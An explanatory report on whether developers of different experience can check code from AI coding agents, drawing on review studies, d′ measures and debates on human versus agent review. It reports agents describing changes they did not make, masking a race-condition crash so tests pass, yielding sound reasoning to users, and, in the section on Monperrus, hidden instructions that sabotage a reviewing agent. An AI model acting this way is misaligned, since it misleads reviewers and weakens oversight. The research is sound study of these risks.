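# Developer experience and the ability to check agent-written code

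## What it takes to catch an error in agent-written code

Code review means reading a proposed change to a program and deciding whether to accept it. Software teams use it to catch defects, find better solutions and spread knowledge of the code among colleagues. For most of its history, the author of the change was another programmer, but now it may be a coding agent, an AI system that plans the work, edits files, runs commands and tests, and returns a change with little step-by-step direction. A chat assistant only supplies code, which the person then has to place and run. Somebody still has to approve what the agent returns, and that person may have programmed for twenty years or for one. Whether this difference in experience matters, and whether people who learn to program alongside AI become able to check its work, depends on what checking involves.

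### What the agent hands over

An agent usually delivers its work as a pull request, a proposed change to a shared codebase that someone reviews before merging. The reviewer gets the diff (the lines added and removed), a written description, and the results of automated tests.

A pull request's description matters a lot to reviewers because it is the quickest way to understand a change that no colleague wrote. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, compared descriptions with code in 23,247 pull requests from five agents and flagged 1.7% as clear mismatches. They also sorted 432 full or partial mismatches by hand and found that the description claimed changes the agent had not made in 45.4% of them and left out significant changes in 22.0%. The 1.7% is a rough estimate, because their automatic score caught only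 55% of the mismatches in a hand-labelled sample, and about a quarter of its flags were wrong. Still, most descriptions seem to match the code, though code can be faulty even when its description is accurate.

Test results have a similar limit, because they cover only the behavior that the tests check. DBGBench's *Automated Repair Techniques*, a guide to a collection of real bugs and their fixes, calls a patch "plausible" if it passes the tests and reserves "correct" for one that would also pass a code review. The guide makes this distinction even for GNU findutils, a set of file-search tools with more than 1,000 test cases.

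*Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (Spinellis, 2026) points out that a programmer who alters unfamiliar code by hand has to understand it first, or the alteration fails. When an agent's change arrives already passing its tests, nothing forces the reviewer to find out whether they have understood it.

### What the reviewer does with it

Gonçalves, Rani and colleagues (2025), in *Code Review Comprehension*, watched ten experienced reviewers think aloud through 25 real reviews. In 23 of them, the reviewer began by building context from the title, the description, the linked issue and earlier discussion. The reviewers then read the code, sometimes ran it, and reached a verdict. They mostly read small changes from top to bottom. For large changes, they reviewed the easy files first, started at the core of the change and followed the data outwards, or split the change into chunks.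 *Code Review as Decision-Making* (2025) also describes reviewers orienting themselves before they read the changed code, then making decisions throughout the rest of the review.

The reviewers compared the code with what they expected and sometimes with an ideal version. One of them read a title about a counter for "lazy loads" (data that a program fetches only when it needs it), guessed that the author would count them per request and log the total, and then found code that did so.

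To catch an error, a reviewer must work out what the change is supposed to do, trace what it does, and compare the two. The reviewer must also notice what is missing, such as an error handler or a test. This is harder because the diff doesn't show absent code, so only a reviewer who expected it will notice that it isn't there.

Reviewers need some basis for their expectations. Half of the reviewers whom Gonçalves and colleagues watched stressed how much it helps to agree on a solution with the author beforehand. With an agent, that agreement may be only a one-sentence request. Even good reviewers sometimes skip some of these steps. One team lead said he trusts the automated tests when a change is really big.

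### A paging function

Suppose a website lists customer records ten to a page, and someone asks an agent for a function that returns the number of pages. The agent writes this:

```
pages = count // page_size
```

An agent might calculate the number of pages needed, at 10 records per page, with Python's `//` operator, which divides and rounds down. This correctly gives 10 pages for 100 records, but it also gives 10 pages for 105, so the last five records, which belong on page 11, never appear. The agent also adds a test that checks that 100 records give 10 pages. The test passes, and the agent's description of the change, "Adds page count, with test", is accurate.

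To see the fault, a reviewer has to know that the operator rounds down, which programmers learn in their first month. They also have to see that a count of 100 can't reveal the fault, because rounding down and rounding up agree only when the count is an exact multiple of the page size. With pages of ten, that is one count in ten. A reviewer who habitually tries awkward values would test 105, or 7, for which the function returns no pages at all. The fix is to round up, for instance with `(count + page_size - 1) // page_size`, and to add a test whose count leaves a remainder.

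The fault also depends on what the number is for. Suppose the rest of the site numbers its pages from zero and treats the result as the number of the last page. Then 10 is the correct result for 105 records, but for 100 records it produces an empty page at the end. The line of code is the same for either use, so a reviewer can identify the fault only by knowing the intent or the code that calls the function.

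### Finding, locating, repairing, explaining

People often use "debugging skill" or "understanding code" to cover at least four separate abilities, which the paging function illustrates. A person may have some of them without the others, and researchers test them in different ways.

Reviewers mostly have to notice faults without being told that there are any. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, gave 146 participants, 105 of them with three or more years of professional experience, a Java change of about 140 lines for managing employees' vacations. The change failed to check its input. In one version, an attacker could slip a database command into a query; in the other, a user could gain by entering a negative number. The researchers asked for an ordinary review and did not mention security. Afterwards they told the participants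 that the change contained a vulnerability, without naming its type or location, and let them look again. Sixty participants, 41% of the total, never found it. But a good share of those who had missed it the first time now did, so they had the knowledge but had not used it. A study that warns its participants at the start will therefore overstate what they would catch at work.

Unprompted detection also depends on factors other than skill, such as the order in which files appear. Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, placed two bugs in different files of one change and varied the file order. Participants were more likely to find a bug when its file came first. One bug was a corner case, an error that shows only at the edge of a function's range, much like the paging error.

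Locating a fault is a different job from noticing one, because the person already knows that something is wrong. A programmer who is told that customers 101 to 105 are missing from the list can work back from the page to the count to the division. *Context-Specific Instruction* (2025), a study of novices learning to debug, put a single logical bug into each C# program and did not let participants change the code. As the study notes, its outcome covers only finding the bug, not diagnosing or repairing it.

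Repairing an error can be easier or harder than either. Once someone has pointed to the division, fixing the page count takes one line, and a student who would have approved the change may fix it in a minute. In larger programs, working out the fix is a separate problem, so *Where is the Bug and How is It Fixed?* (2017), the paper behind DBGBench, records the fault's location, diagnosis and patch separately for 27 real errors in open-source C projects. The data come from hundreds of debugging sessions with professionals, some of whom submitted incorrect patches even though they knew there was a bug.

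Comprehension questions test whether a reader knows what a piece of code does. A common form, according to *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension* (2021), is to have people predict what the code will print and to score them on accuracy or on time to the correct answer. A careful reader who is asked what the paging function returns for 105 records answers 10 and gets full marks, but may never consider whether 10 is the right number of pages. Some studies of learning with AI help use quiz scores as their outcome. A good score is evidence of a skill that review needs, but the quiz doesn't test whether the reader compares what the code does with what it was meant to do. Nor is reading code always necessary to detect a fault, since a tester can find this one by loading 105 records and clicking to the end.

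### Hits, false alarms and d′

Researchers usually measure detection by deliberately adding known faults to code and calculating the detection rate, which is the share of these seeded faults that a reviewer reports. On its own, this measure gives a high score to a reviewer who flags everything.

Suppose two reviewers, A and B, each see 10 faulty changes and 10 sound ones. Both flag 8 of the faulty changes, a detection rate of 80%, but A also flags 2 of the sound changes and B flags 7. B's objections are almost no evidence that a change is faulty, because B flags sound changes nearly as often as faulty ones.

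Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick a signal out of noise, puts a number on this. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied it to people who check AI outputs, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) uses it in the same way, adding that poor attention, motivation or training can keep an overseer from noticing the relevant cue. The sensitivity index is

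d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where the hit rate is the detection rate, the false-alarm rate is the share of sound changes flagged, and z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of the normal (bell) curve, in standard deviations. z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is about 0.84 and z(0.2) is about −0.84. For reviewer A, d′ is 0.84 + 0.84, or about 1.68. For reviewer B it is 0.84 − 0.52, or about 0.32. Someone who flags at random scores around 0.

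A companion measure, the criterion c, measures how readily a person raises a flag. It is minus half the sum of the same two z values, so it is negative for people who flag easily. The table adds two reviewers, C and D, to illustrate the criterion.

| Reviewer | Faulty changes flagged | Sound changes flagged | Correct verdicts | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 16 of 20 | 1.68 | 0.00 |
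| B | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 11 of 20 | 0.32 | −0.68 |
| C | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 16 of 20 | 1.81 | −0.38 |
| D | 7 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 16 of 20 | 1.81 | 0.38 |

C and D are equally accurate and equally good at telling faulty changes from sound ones, but D lets three faulty changes through and C only one, which would matter to a team that ships payment software. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found a similar shift in an experiment with 290 people who judged whether a set of words contained a given theme. Those who saw an AI recommendation said yes on weaker evidence than those who worked alone, though overall accuracy did not differ significantly. Task knowledge was associated with better discrimination (d′) but had no effect on the threshold for saying yes (c). The participants were lay people doing word puzzles, so it is a guess whether programmers shift in the same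 way when an agent presents its work as finished.

With only twenty changes, d′ is also jumpy. Had B flagged 6 sound changes instead of 7, the score would have been 0.59.

A bigger difficulty is that many code review experiments do not yield a d′ at all. Braz and colleagues gave every participant a faulty change, so nobody could raise a false alarm on a sound one. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, had 29 developers review small programs containing 48 seeded issues in total. Working without AI help, they found a median of 50% of the issues in a program. Most of the seeded issues concerned maintainability, such as duplicated code or misleading comments, so this figure is not the share of bugs found. The developers also reported issues that nobody had planted, and two outside programmers had to judge how serious these were. *Can Agentic Code Review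 Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026), a benchmark for AI reviewers, has the same problem, because its list of vulnerabilities is incomplete and a report that matches none of them may still be right. *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist based and Ad Hoc Code Reading* (2009) counted false positives alongside the share of seeded defects found. Such a count gives some information about false alarms, but it is not a rate, because a free-form review has no fixed number of sound items to divide by.

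### Who counts as experienced

Studies that compare novices with experienced developers define the two groups differently, so the same graduate student could count as an expert in one study and a novice in another. *Using Students as Experimental Subjects in Software Engineering Research* (2015) reviews one experiment in which the novices were undergraduates and the experts were graduate students, and another in which the novices were 21 advanced students and the experts were 30 professionals.

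Developers' ratings of their own skill may be a better measure of it than years of programming, though years look more objective. *A Family of Experiments on Test-Driven Development* (2020) first grouped participants by years of experience: under two was "inexperienced", two to five "novice", five to ten "intermediate", and more than ten "expert". After several experiments, the researchers asked participants to rate themselves instead, because people with completely different experience fell into the same band. In *Correlates of Programmer Efficacy and Their Link to Experience* (2023), years of programming had a correlation of only 0.15 with performance, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. For people's ratings of themselves against their peers, the correlation was 0.59. The study measured comprehension, however, and people's ratings of how well they read code may not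 reflect the faults they fail to notice.

Job titles are also an inconsistent measure of experience. Gonçalves and colleagues asked companies to recommend great reviewers, and one of those recommended was a "senior developer" with three years of programming, two of reviewing and one on the project. Another participant had programmed for 37 years and also had one year on the project. Few studies could show which of the two is the more experienced reviewer of that code, because few measure experience with the task itself. In *Synthesizing Research on Programmers' Mental Models of Programs, Tasks and Concepts*, Heinonen, Lehtelä and colleagues (2022) found 63 studies that took experience into account, and only ten of them considered experience with the particular kind of task.

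Familiarity with the codebase or library helps reviewers catch errors, but it is also what experiments most often remove on purpose. Braz and colleagues wrote their Java change from scratch so that nobody would have a head start. That is sound design, but it removes knowledge that working reviewers rely on. One technical lead in the study by Gonçalves and colleagues moved through a change without stopping to think, which she attributed to her extensive knowledge of the code and her role in checking everything that enters it. She said she might need an hour for a completely new kind of change. In the paging case, a junior employee who worked on the customer list last month knows whether its pages are numbered from zero or from one. A veteran from another team has to realize that the numbering needs checking and then look it up.

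## Three views on whether less experienced developers can check agents' work

Catching the paging error required knowing how division rounds, knowing the website, and having a habit of trying awkward numbers. Programmers used to pick this up by writing code. Now that agents write much of the code, people disagree about whether newcomers will still learn these things and how much it will matter if they don't.

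Most of the arguments fall into three groups. On the practice view, people learn to judge code by writing it, getting it wrong and finding out why, so those who skip that experience can't supervise an agent. On the teaching view, the outcome depends on how people use AI, and they can learn to check code as a separate skill. On the automation view, agents will do the reviewing, so a shortage of capable human reviewers matters less. Some writers hold parts of more than one view.

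### The practice view: judgment comes from writing code

In *Redefining the Software Engineering Profession for AI*, Russinovich and Hanselman of Microsoft describe a coding agent working on a program that kept crashing because of a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on the order in which simultaneous operations finish. The agent inserted a pause, which can hide such a crash from the tests but does not coordinate the operations. Russinovich and Hanselman think an early-career developer might accept the change as a fix once the tests stopped failing.

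Asking the agent to justify itself doesn't help that developer much. When the user challenged the pause, the agent admitted its reasoning was flawed, but agents also give up correct reasoning when a user suggests it might be wrong. So the agent's answer is useful mainly to someone who could have judged the change without it. In this case, according to Russinovich and Hanselman, that means an engineer who knows how programs coordinate simultaneous work, which tools this program uses to do it, and how the code fits together.

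Engineers have traditionally learned such things by starting with simple bug fixes and small features. Through this work they learned the project's standards, architecture and test systems, and some went on to lead teams. If agents take over the small tasks, newcomers lose the work their seniors learned from. Russinovich and Hanselman quote the business scholar Ethan Mollick, who says of expertise in general that people who hand a task to AI also lose a chance to build the judgment needed to evaluate the result.

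Anthropic (2025), which makes the Claude models, surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. Some feared losing their own deeper skills, which they need to write and critique code. A security engineer recalled that Claude had proposed something "really smart in the dangerous way", the kind of thing a very talented junior might propose and only someone with experience would recognize as a problem.

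Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, set out the reasoning in more detail than anyone else here and tested part of it. Their argument runs from AI help to weaker supervision in six steps, which have very different support:

1. **People remain responsible for code that AI writes, so they need the knowledge to find and fix its errors.** This is a premise. Shen and Tamkin draw it from earlier automation, such as factory robots, which moved workers from doing a task to supervising it.
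2. **People gain that knowledge by doing the work.** Shen and Tamkin take this from theories of experiential learning, which connect learning new concepts with completing real tasks.
3. **Generating code with AI is a shortcut that gets the task done without much learning.** They call this a hypothesis, and it is the step they tested. In a randomized experiment, developers who learned a new programming library with a chat assistant scored lower on a quiz afterwards than those who learned it without one.
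4. **The missing ingredient is the experience of hitting errors and resolving them.** The group without AI ran into more errors, and the largest gap in scores was on debugging questions. But the researchers didn't control how many errors each person met, so this is an inference. Shen and Tamkin attribute that group's learning to meeting errors and resolving them independently, though elsewhere they write more cautiously that errors "may play a significant role".
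5. **A lower quiz score means weaker supervision.** This is an assumption. The quiz covered debugging, code reading and concepts because Shen and Tamkin consider these important for overseeing AI, but it didn't ask anyone to review a change of the kind an agent submits.
6. **The loss lasts, and agents make it worse.** This is also an assumption. The experiment took about an hour. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss with coding agents because these demand even less participation than a chat assistant, and they leave the test of that to future work.

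The argument is also about novice workers, but only four of the 52 participants had coded for three years or less. The others had more experience and were new only to the library. Someone who already knows how to debug may lose less by skipping the errors in one library than a beginner who skips them everywhere, but the experiment can't show whether this is true. Shen and Tamkin conclude only that, as companies have AI write more of their code, people "may not possess the necessary skills" to validate that code if using AI held back their learning.

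### The teaching view: people can learn to check

Shen and Tamkin's results are also some of the best evidence for the teaching view. Participants who asked the assistant for explanations, or asked it only conceptual questions, averaged 65% or more on the quiz, while those who relied on it to write or debug their code averaged below 40%. If that difference comes from how they used the assistant, the remedy is to change how people use it. However, participants chose how to use it, so the high scorers may simply have been stronger or more curious programmers.

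The other half of the teaching view is that schools and employers can train people to evaluate code directly, and many computing educators want to try. *AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* (Akbar, Challen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2026 online workshop with 73 participants. One group discussed assignments in which students test, critique and repair AI-written code. The group broadly agreed that courses should introduce these skills much earlier than most do now, starting with correctness and style and moving on to efficiency and design. Its argument to skeptical students was that employers expect engineers to evaluate, debug and justify a solution whether a person or a machine wrote it.

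*Reshaping Undergraduate Computer Science Education in the Generative AI Era* (2026) reports a similar wish among educators. A recurring criterion for new teaching methods was that students should be able to state clearly what a program must do and then verify what the AI returns.

Research on learning gives some reason to expect this to work. In *Is Solving Better Than Evaluating GenAI Solutions?*, Dickey, Mertzanidis and Psomas (2026) cite experiments in which studying incorrect examples improved people's understanding, especially when they also had to explain the mistake. They recommend asking students to state what a solution claims, find the first step that fails, explain why it fails, and propose a correction. For the paging function, a student would have to write that it should return the number of pages needed, identify the division as the step that drops the remainder, show that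 105 records come out as 10 pages, and round up instead. This is much closer to a real review than a quiz question about what the function prints. In their own trial with 220 algorithms students, though, those who evaluated AI solutions did no better or worse on exams than those who solved the problems themselves.

Supporters of the teaching view disagree about whether students must learn to write code first. Some educators at the workshop thought that reading code may become more important than writing it. Others compared critiquing code without knowing programming fundamentals to critiquing music without knowing theory. One proposal was to have students critique code before they are able to, so that failing motivates them to learn the fundamentals. Educators who accept that a critic needs fundamentals are close to the practice view, and disagree with its supporters only about how much code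 students must write by hand to learn them.

*Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (Cassee, Akirmak and colleagues, 2026) reports findings that fit either side of that disagreement. Among 43 senior students on a semester-long team project, some stopped judging the AI's work and got stuck in code they couldn't understand. Others kept their judgment or regained it during the course, with help from a lecture, a lab and looser deadlines. But the judgment of those who recovered depended on knowing the technologies the AI was using, as well as on techniques such as having it work in small steps they could test.

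Engineering managers usually put the teaching view into practice by having juniors work closely with seniors. In *AI-coding tools could be breaking the junior engineer pipeline* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Adrian Harwood, who heads research software engineering at the University of Manchester, says he thinks it is futile to stop juniors using AI. His department instead teaches them "how to police the tool" by reviewing its output and understanding why some of its choices might cause trouble. No junior there does a project alone, and senior engineers review juniors' pull requests, including the AI-written parts, to point out problems the juniors don't yet have the experience to see.

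Russinovich and Hanselman propose organizing this on a larger scale through a "preceptor" program, in which a trained senior engineer works with three to five early-career developers for at least a year on prompting, debugging and reviewing. They also suggest a beginner's mode for coding assistants that would ask the learner questions before generating any code. They share the practice view's diagnosis but propose a remedy from the teaching view. The diagnosis and remedy are compatible if what juniors need is contact with errors and explanations, which a mentor can arrange even when an agent writes the code.

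On this view, the need for training also grows as agents improve. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026), a study of what AI lets developers do, concludes that AI supplies skill faster than it can reliably judge the results, and that developers must keep closing the gap with their own judgment.

### The automation view: agents will do the reviewing

Monperrus (2026), a software researcher at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, rejects the assumption that a person has to close that gap. *The End of Code Review* argues that coding agents have made mandatory human review unnecessary for most changes. The paper combines existing evidence about agents with an argument about what review is for, and presents no new experiment.

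The evidence about agents starts with SWE-bench, a benchmark that tests whether an AI system can resolve real issues from Python projects. An early GPT-4 setup resolved about 1.7% of the tasks, and by late 2025 the top agents resolved more than 70%. These results measure repair, since somebody has already reported the issue in each task. For evidence on finding faults, Monperrus relies on studies of AI reviewers. He reads one of them as showing that the AI's comments are at least comparable to those of trained people in a significant fraction of cases.

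He then takes the recognized goals of code review one at a time:

- **Finding defects.** Human reviewers are unreliable at catching deep faults in logic. Monperrus cites research at Microsoft in which most review comments concerned style, small improvements and questions about intent. An agent can trace how data moves through a program, compare a change with the full test suite and the history of each function, and do this for every change without getting tired. It can also write a fix and run the tests again.
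- **Enforcing style and standards.** Automatic tools already check formatting. Agents can extend this to naming, documentation and the customary way of using a library.
- **Security.** Monperrus treats this separately because reviewers' attention is most overloaded here. He argues that agents can work through the known classes of vulnerability far more systematically than a developer doing an improvised review.
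- **Spreading knowledge.** Agents can write explanations, summaries of the architecture and updated documentation whenever a change goes in. Monperrus considers this more reliable than the incidental comments of a busy colleague.
- **Keeping the team aware of changes.** Monperrus lists this among the goals that agents can meet but doesn't argue for it separately. He does concede a "genuine risk" that teams will lose the informal conversations through which unwritten knowledge and culture spread, and suggests pair programming and structured mentoring to replace them.

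Monperrus calls having a person approve each agent-written change a dead end, for two reasons. First, he thinks it provides little assurance. An agent can produce hundreds of lines of plausible, consistent code containing a subtle error that is hard to spot in a diff. The code looks right, the tests pass, and careful scrutiny takes too much effort, so the reviewer approves the change. Second, human review doesn't scale. Agents increase the number of changes but not the hours available to read them, so either the queue grows or people read faster and less carefully. He would have an independent agent review each change and call in a person when that agent is uncertain or the change exceeds a set level of risk.

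Monperrus's third claim is that having people review routine changes is no longer worth the cost. Developers at large organizations spend 10–15% of their working hours on review, and changes often wait more than a day for comments. As agents catch more defects, fewer are left for a person to find, but an hour of that person's time costs as much as before. Suppose a review takes half an hour and each defect that reaches users takes 20 hours of work to deal with. If people catch a defect the agents missed in one change out of 20, a review saves an hour on average, which is more time than it takes. If they do so in one change out of 100, it saves only 12 minutes. Monperrus's claim depends on how often people catch what agents miss, but he gives no measurement of this.

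Monperrus also answers five objections. Agents can silently approve a faulty change, so he would run several independent ones, require them to agree, and train them to report uncertainty. A model may overlook the same vulnerabilities that it tends to write, so he would give security checks to specialized models. He argues that design documents and dedicated reviews protect architecture better than reading individual changes does. He likewise thinks ethics belongs in setting requirements and in monitoring software after release. He leaves the objection about sabotage most open, acknowledging that there is no complete defense against an attacker who hides instructions to the reviewing agent inside the code.

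He still leaves some decisions to people: high-risk changes, new architectural choices, regulated code for which a named person must bear legal responsibility, and changes whose correctness depends on requirements that no agent has been able to see. The last category could be large. For example, it includes the paging function if nobody has written down whether the customer list numbers its pages from zero or from one.

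A team at OpenAI has worked roughly as Monperrus recommends. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a product that three engineers, later seven, built in five months without writing any code by hand. Agents produced about a million lines of code and about 1,500 merged pull requests. People could review these but didn't have to, and agents did almost all the reviewing, going back and forth until the agent reviewers approved the changes. The engineers wrote their preferences into automatic rules instead of repeating them in comments. Lopopolo warns that the approach depends on heavy investment in that particular codebase, and that nobody yet knows whether such a system stays coherent over years. OpenAI also runs automated review on every internal pull request across the company, though that alone doesn't mean people have stopped reading them.

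Many engineers welcome AI reviewers without going this far. Osmani (2026), in *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works*, would use them for a first pass but still have a person approve the code in teams, because someone has to take responsibility for it. He also asks how an engineer on call at 2 a.m. will debug code that even its supposed author can't explain.

Some people who teach code reading have nevertheless come to hold the automation view. One educator at the July workshop had designed a course on code reading that spring. Six months later, she had just spent a week having one model write code, a second review it and the first apply the fixes, and she no longer believed students would need the skill. Another participant replied that code exists because ordinary language is ambiguous. A model that turns a request into a program has to choose one interpretation of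 the request, and only someone who can read the program can check whether that interpretation is what the person meant.

### Where the predictions differ

The three views lead to different expectations on five questions. Monperrus does not discuss how beginners learn to program, so the automation view's answers on learning are inferences from his argument.

| Question | Practice view | Teaching view | Automation view |
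|---|---|---|---|
| Does experience improve detection? | Yes, especially for faults that depend on how a whole system behaves | Yes, but training can close much of the gap | Not enough to make human review of agent-written code reliable |
| Does AI help stop the skill from forming? | Yes, when AI does the work people would have learned from, and more so with agents | Only when people delegate without trying to understand | Perhaps, but this matters little for routine changes |
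| Can people learn checking directly? | Only in part, because checking draws on experience of writing code | Yes, through exercises and supervised review | Perhaps, but learning to specify and direct work is more useful |
| Will juniors still get practice? | Less, as agents take the simple tasks and employers hire fewer beginners | Yes, where employers provide mentors and time | Less through review, so teams need other forms of mentoring |
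| Will people still need to read code? | Yes, because they remain responsible for it | Yes, and they will read more than they write | Mainly for high-risk, novel or regulated changes |

Both the practice and teaching views imply that experienced developers find more errors, so confirming this would not decide between them. A better test would compare juniors who have trained in review but written little code with juniors who have written a lot of code but had no review training. If experienced developers missed as many errors in agent-written code as juniors do, Monperrus would have the better case, at least against relying on human approval.

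The practice and teaching views differ most over how much people learn when they use AI thoughtfully. Both expect someone who pastes in whole solutions to learn little. To find out whether asking for explanations protects the skill, researchers would have to assign people to work that way, because those who choose to may already differ from the rest.

Whether juniors get practice depends partly on how much time seniors have. In *From Junior to Senior* (2026), one senior engineer uses review comments to teach, while another warns that reviewers facing "tons of code" from AI become too exhausted to take it all in. The teaching view requires these seniors to have time to mentor, which they might have if agents took over routine reviews, as Monperrus wants.

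But the automation view also has a problem with the supply of capable reviewers. Monperrus leaves the changes that are hardest to judge to people, and he expects developers to move from reading lines of code to judging whole systems. If the practice view is right that this judgment comes from practice, a profession that hands routine coding and review to agents will eventually have fewer people who can handle the cases agents pass up to them.

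## Whether experienced developers find more errors

When researchers plant faults in code and ask people to review it, years of programming experience are a poor predictor of who finds them. This goes against both the practice view and the teaching view, which imply that an experienced developer will catch faults that a newcomer misses.

Most of these experiments used code that people wrote, so they provide a baseline for how much a developer's experience helps them find faults in another person's code. The experiments that involve AI are smaller, and most of them measure something other than finding faults.

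### Reviews of human-written code

In the study by Braz and colleagues, 146 people reviewed vacation-management code. Forty-one of them (28%) had less than three years of professional development experience, and 18% had more than eleven. Eighty reviewed a version with a database flaw known as SQL injection, and the other 66 reviewed a version that pays an employee who "buys" a negative number of vacation days.

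Braz and colleagues used logistic regression to estimate how each factor changed the odds of finding the flaw, with the other factors held fixed. Years of experience with professional development, Java or databases made no significant difference. People who reviewed code more often were more likely to find the flaw, and so were people who thought about vulnerabilities while writing their own code.

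Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) ran a similar experiment with 150 people, 82% of whom had more than two years of professional experience. Every participant reviewed code with the same two flaws. It used MD5, a password-scrambling algorithm that attackers can now break quickly, and it wrote sensitive data to a log. Years of experience again made no significant difference for either flaw. Frequent practice at reviewing code didn't help this time, so the earlier finding that it does may not be solid. Thinking about security while coding helped people find the log leak but made no clear difference for MD5.

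The type of flaw and being told to look for security problems both mattered far more than experience. The table combines the two experiments. For the vacation code, the last column counts everyone who found the flaw on the first attempt or on a second attempt after a warning. For the password code, it shows a separate group whom the researchers told from the start to focus on security.

| Flaw | Found with no mention of security | Found when told to look |
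|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 52 of 80 (65%) | 65 of 80 (81%) |
| Negative number of vacation days | 14 of 66 (21%) | 21 of 66 (32%) |
| Passwords scrambled with MD5 | 7 of 33 (21%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| Sensitive data written to a log | 1 of 33 (3%) | 19 of 41 (46%) |

The middle column supports Monperrus's view that human approval is a weak safeguard. Most of these reviewers were working developers, and for three of the four flaws, at least three-quarters of the reviewers missed the flaw. The last column supports his view less, since a short instruction recovered much of the loss in the password experiment. Adding a security checklist didn't improve on the instruction alone.

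In an earlier experiment, more experienced reviewers were also not necessarily more accurate. Thirty hired developers reviewed a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities, and none found all seven. Braz and colleagues cite this experiment as a sign that manual security review is not very effective. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so some of the difference between reviewers may lie in how readily they report a problem (the criterion c) rather than how well they tell faulty code from sound code (d′).

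Security flaws are a special case, because a developer can work for decades without learning much about them. The 48 issues that Tufano and colleagues planted were more ordinary, such as duplicated code, misleading comments and errors in logic. The programs were small and familiar, including a stopwatch, a to-do list and a game of tic-tac-toe. The 29 reviewers had between 3 and 35 years of programming experience, with a median of 10. Each extra year was associated with very slightly lower odds of finding an issue, but the difference could easily be due to chance. More experienced reviewers also did not report significantly more issues in total, comment on more lines or finish sooner.

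### How much these results rule out

"No significant effect" can mean that experience doesn't matter or that the experiment couldn't detect its effect. Suppose 150 people each review code containing one flaw, half of them are experienced, and about half of all reviewers find the flaw. If the experienced group's true detection rate were 10 percentage points higher, an experiment of this size would still miss the difference about three times in four. It would reliably detect only a gap of about 22 points or more.

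The figures from Braz and colleagues for the log leak leave the effect of experience very uncertain. They sorted professional experience into six brackets, from none to eleven years or more. If each bracket is treated as one step in the model, moving from two years to eleven or more barely changes the estimated odds of finding the leak. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about a third of the original odds to nearly three times those odds, so the data are compatible with either a large advantage or a large disadvantage for veterans.

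The experiment by Tufano and colleagues allows a firmer answer because each reviewer dealt with several issues. For a reviewer with a 50% chance of finding a given issue, another ten years of experience would change that chance to an estimated 46%, with a 95% interval from about 35% to 57%. So an extra decade probably doesn't help much on small, self-contained programs. The interval should probably be wider, though, because the study's model appears to treat issues found by the same reviewer as independent. Also, in a third of the reviews, the researchers gave reviewers a list of every planted issue, so experience could make little difference.

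Everyone in that experiment had programmed for at least three years. If most of the relevant learning happens in the first two or three, a comparison between developers with 5 and 20 years of experience would find no difference, even though complete beginners would do much worse. The vacation experiment did include people with little professional experience, but its regression held constant how often people reviewed code, how familiar they were with vulnerabilities and how much they thought about them. Developers may pick up these habits and this knowledge over the years. If so, the regression would show no separate effect of experience, even if veterans find more flaws overall. Its result means that years of experience help little in predicting how well someone reviews once a team knows that person's habits and knowledge. A team that knows only how long two people have programmed might still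 do better to pick the veteran.

These experiments therefore don't refute the practice view. Its supporters could reply that judgment comes from particular kinds of work, which years of experience measure only crudely. But the experiments are evidence against the simpler belief that developers keep getting better at detecting errors as they gain years of experience, and a company that assigns reviewers by seniority is acting on that belief.

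### Experiments with AI

Tufano and colleagues also tested what happens when reviewers start from an AI's comments. Each participant was assigned up to three reviews, each under a different condition: working alone, starting from a review by GPT-4, or starting from the full list of planted issues, which the researchers presented as an automated review. The median reviewer found 50% of the planted issues with or without GPT-4's review. GPT-4's reviews already identified 42% of the issues on average, so reviewers added little. They mostly kept GPT-4's comments and focused on the code it had commented on. Reviewers who started from its review commented on 371 different lines, compared with 484 for those working alone.

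The analysis doesn't show whether experienced reviewers were better at finding faults that the AI's comments missed, because it estimates one effect of experience across all three conditions and never tests whether that effect changes when AI is present. The code under review was also human-written. A current model would probably catch more of the faults than GPT-4 did, but this wouldn't show whether experienced reviewers are better at catching the ones it misses.

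One debugging experiment compared novices and experienced programmers with and without AI. In *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?*, Huang, Mustafin and colleagues (2025) gave 25 volunteers up to two hours to repair nine faulty programs. Ten could ask GPT-4o mini, a small chat model from OpenAI, and fifteen had no AI. The programs were in Eiffel, a language that lets programmers state what each piece of code must achieve. A fix counted only if a tool called AutoProof could prove mathematically that the code met those statements.

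Overall, the group without AI solved more tasks. Huang and colleagues also split participants at about five years of programming experience. Novices with AI solved clearly more tasks than novices without it, but among experienced programmers, those without AI did better, by a smaller margin. The experienced programmers also used AI much less, sending an average of 4.9 prompts compared with 25 for novices. Huang and colleagues suggest that experienced people recognize useful advice sooner and discard the rest.

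It is plausible that experienced developers find more errors, but the sample is too small to be reliable. Only ten people had the AI, so dividing them by experience leaves very few in each group, and Huang and colleagues ran no statistical tests for that reason. Four more volunteers had been assigned to the AI group but never took part, which may have made the two groups less comparable. The result also depends on the kind of experience. People who had used Eiffel for a long time seemed to benefit most from AI, whereas people with long experience of programming in general tended to do worse with it.

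This experiment measures repair, so even a larger version would provide little evidence about how well developers judge whether to approve an agent's changes. The participants knew that each program was faulty, and AutoProof identified which stated condition it couldn't verify. In one task, a clock accepted 24 as an hour, although its hours run from 0 to 23. A reviewer would have to notice that fault without being told. AI might help novices a great deal with repairs, but they might still be unable to spot such a fault in a change that looks finished.

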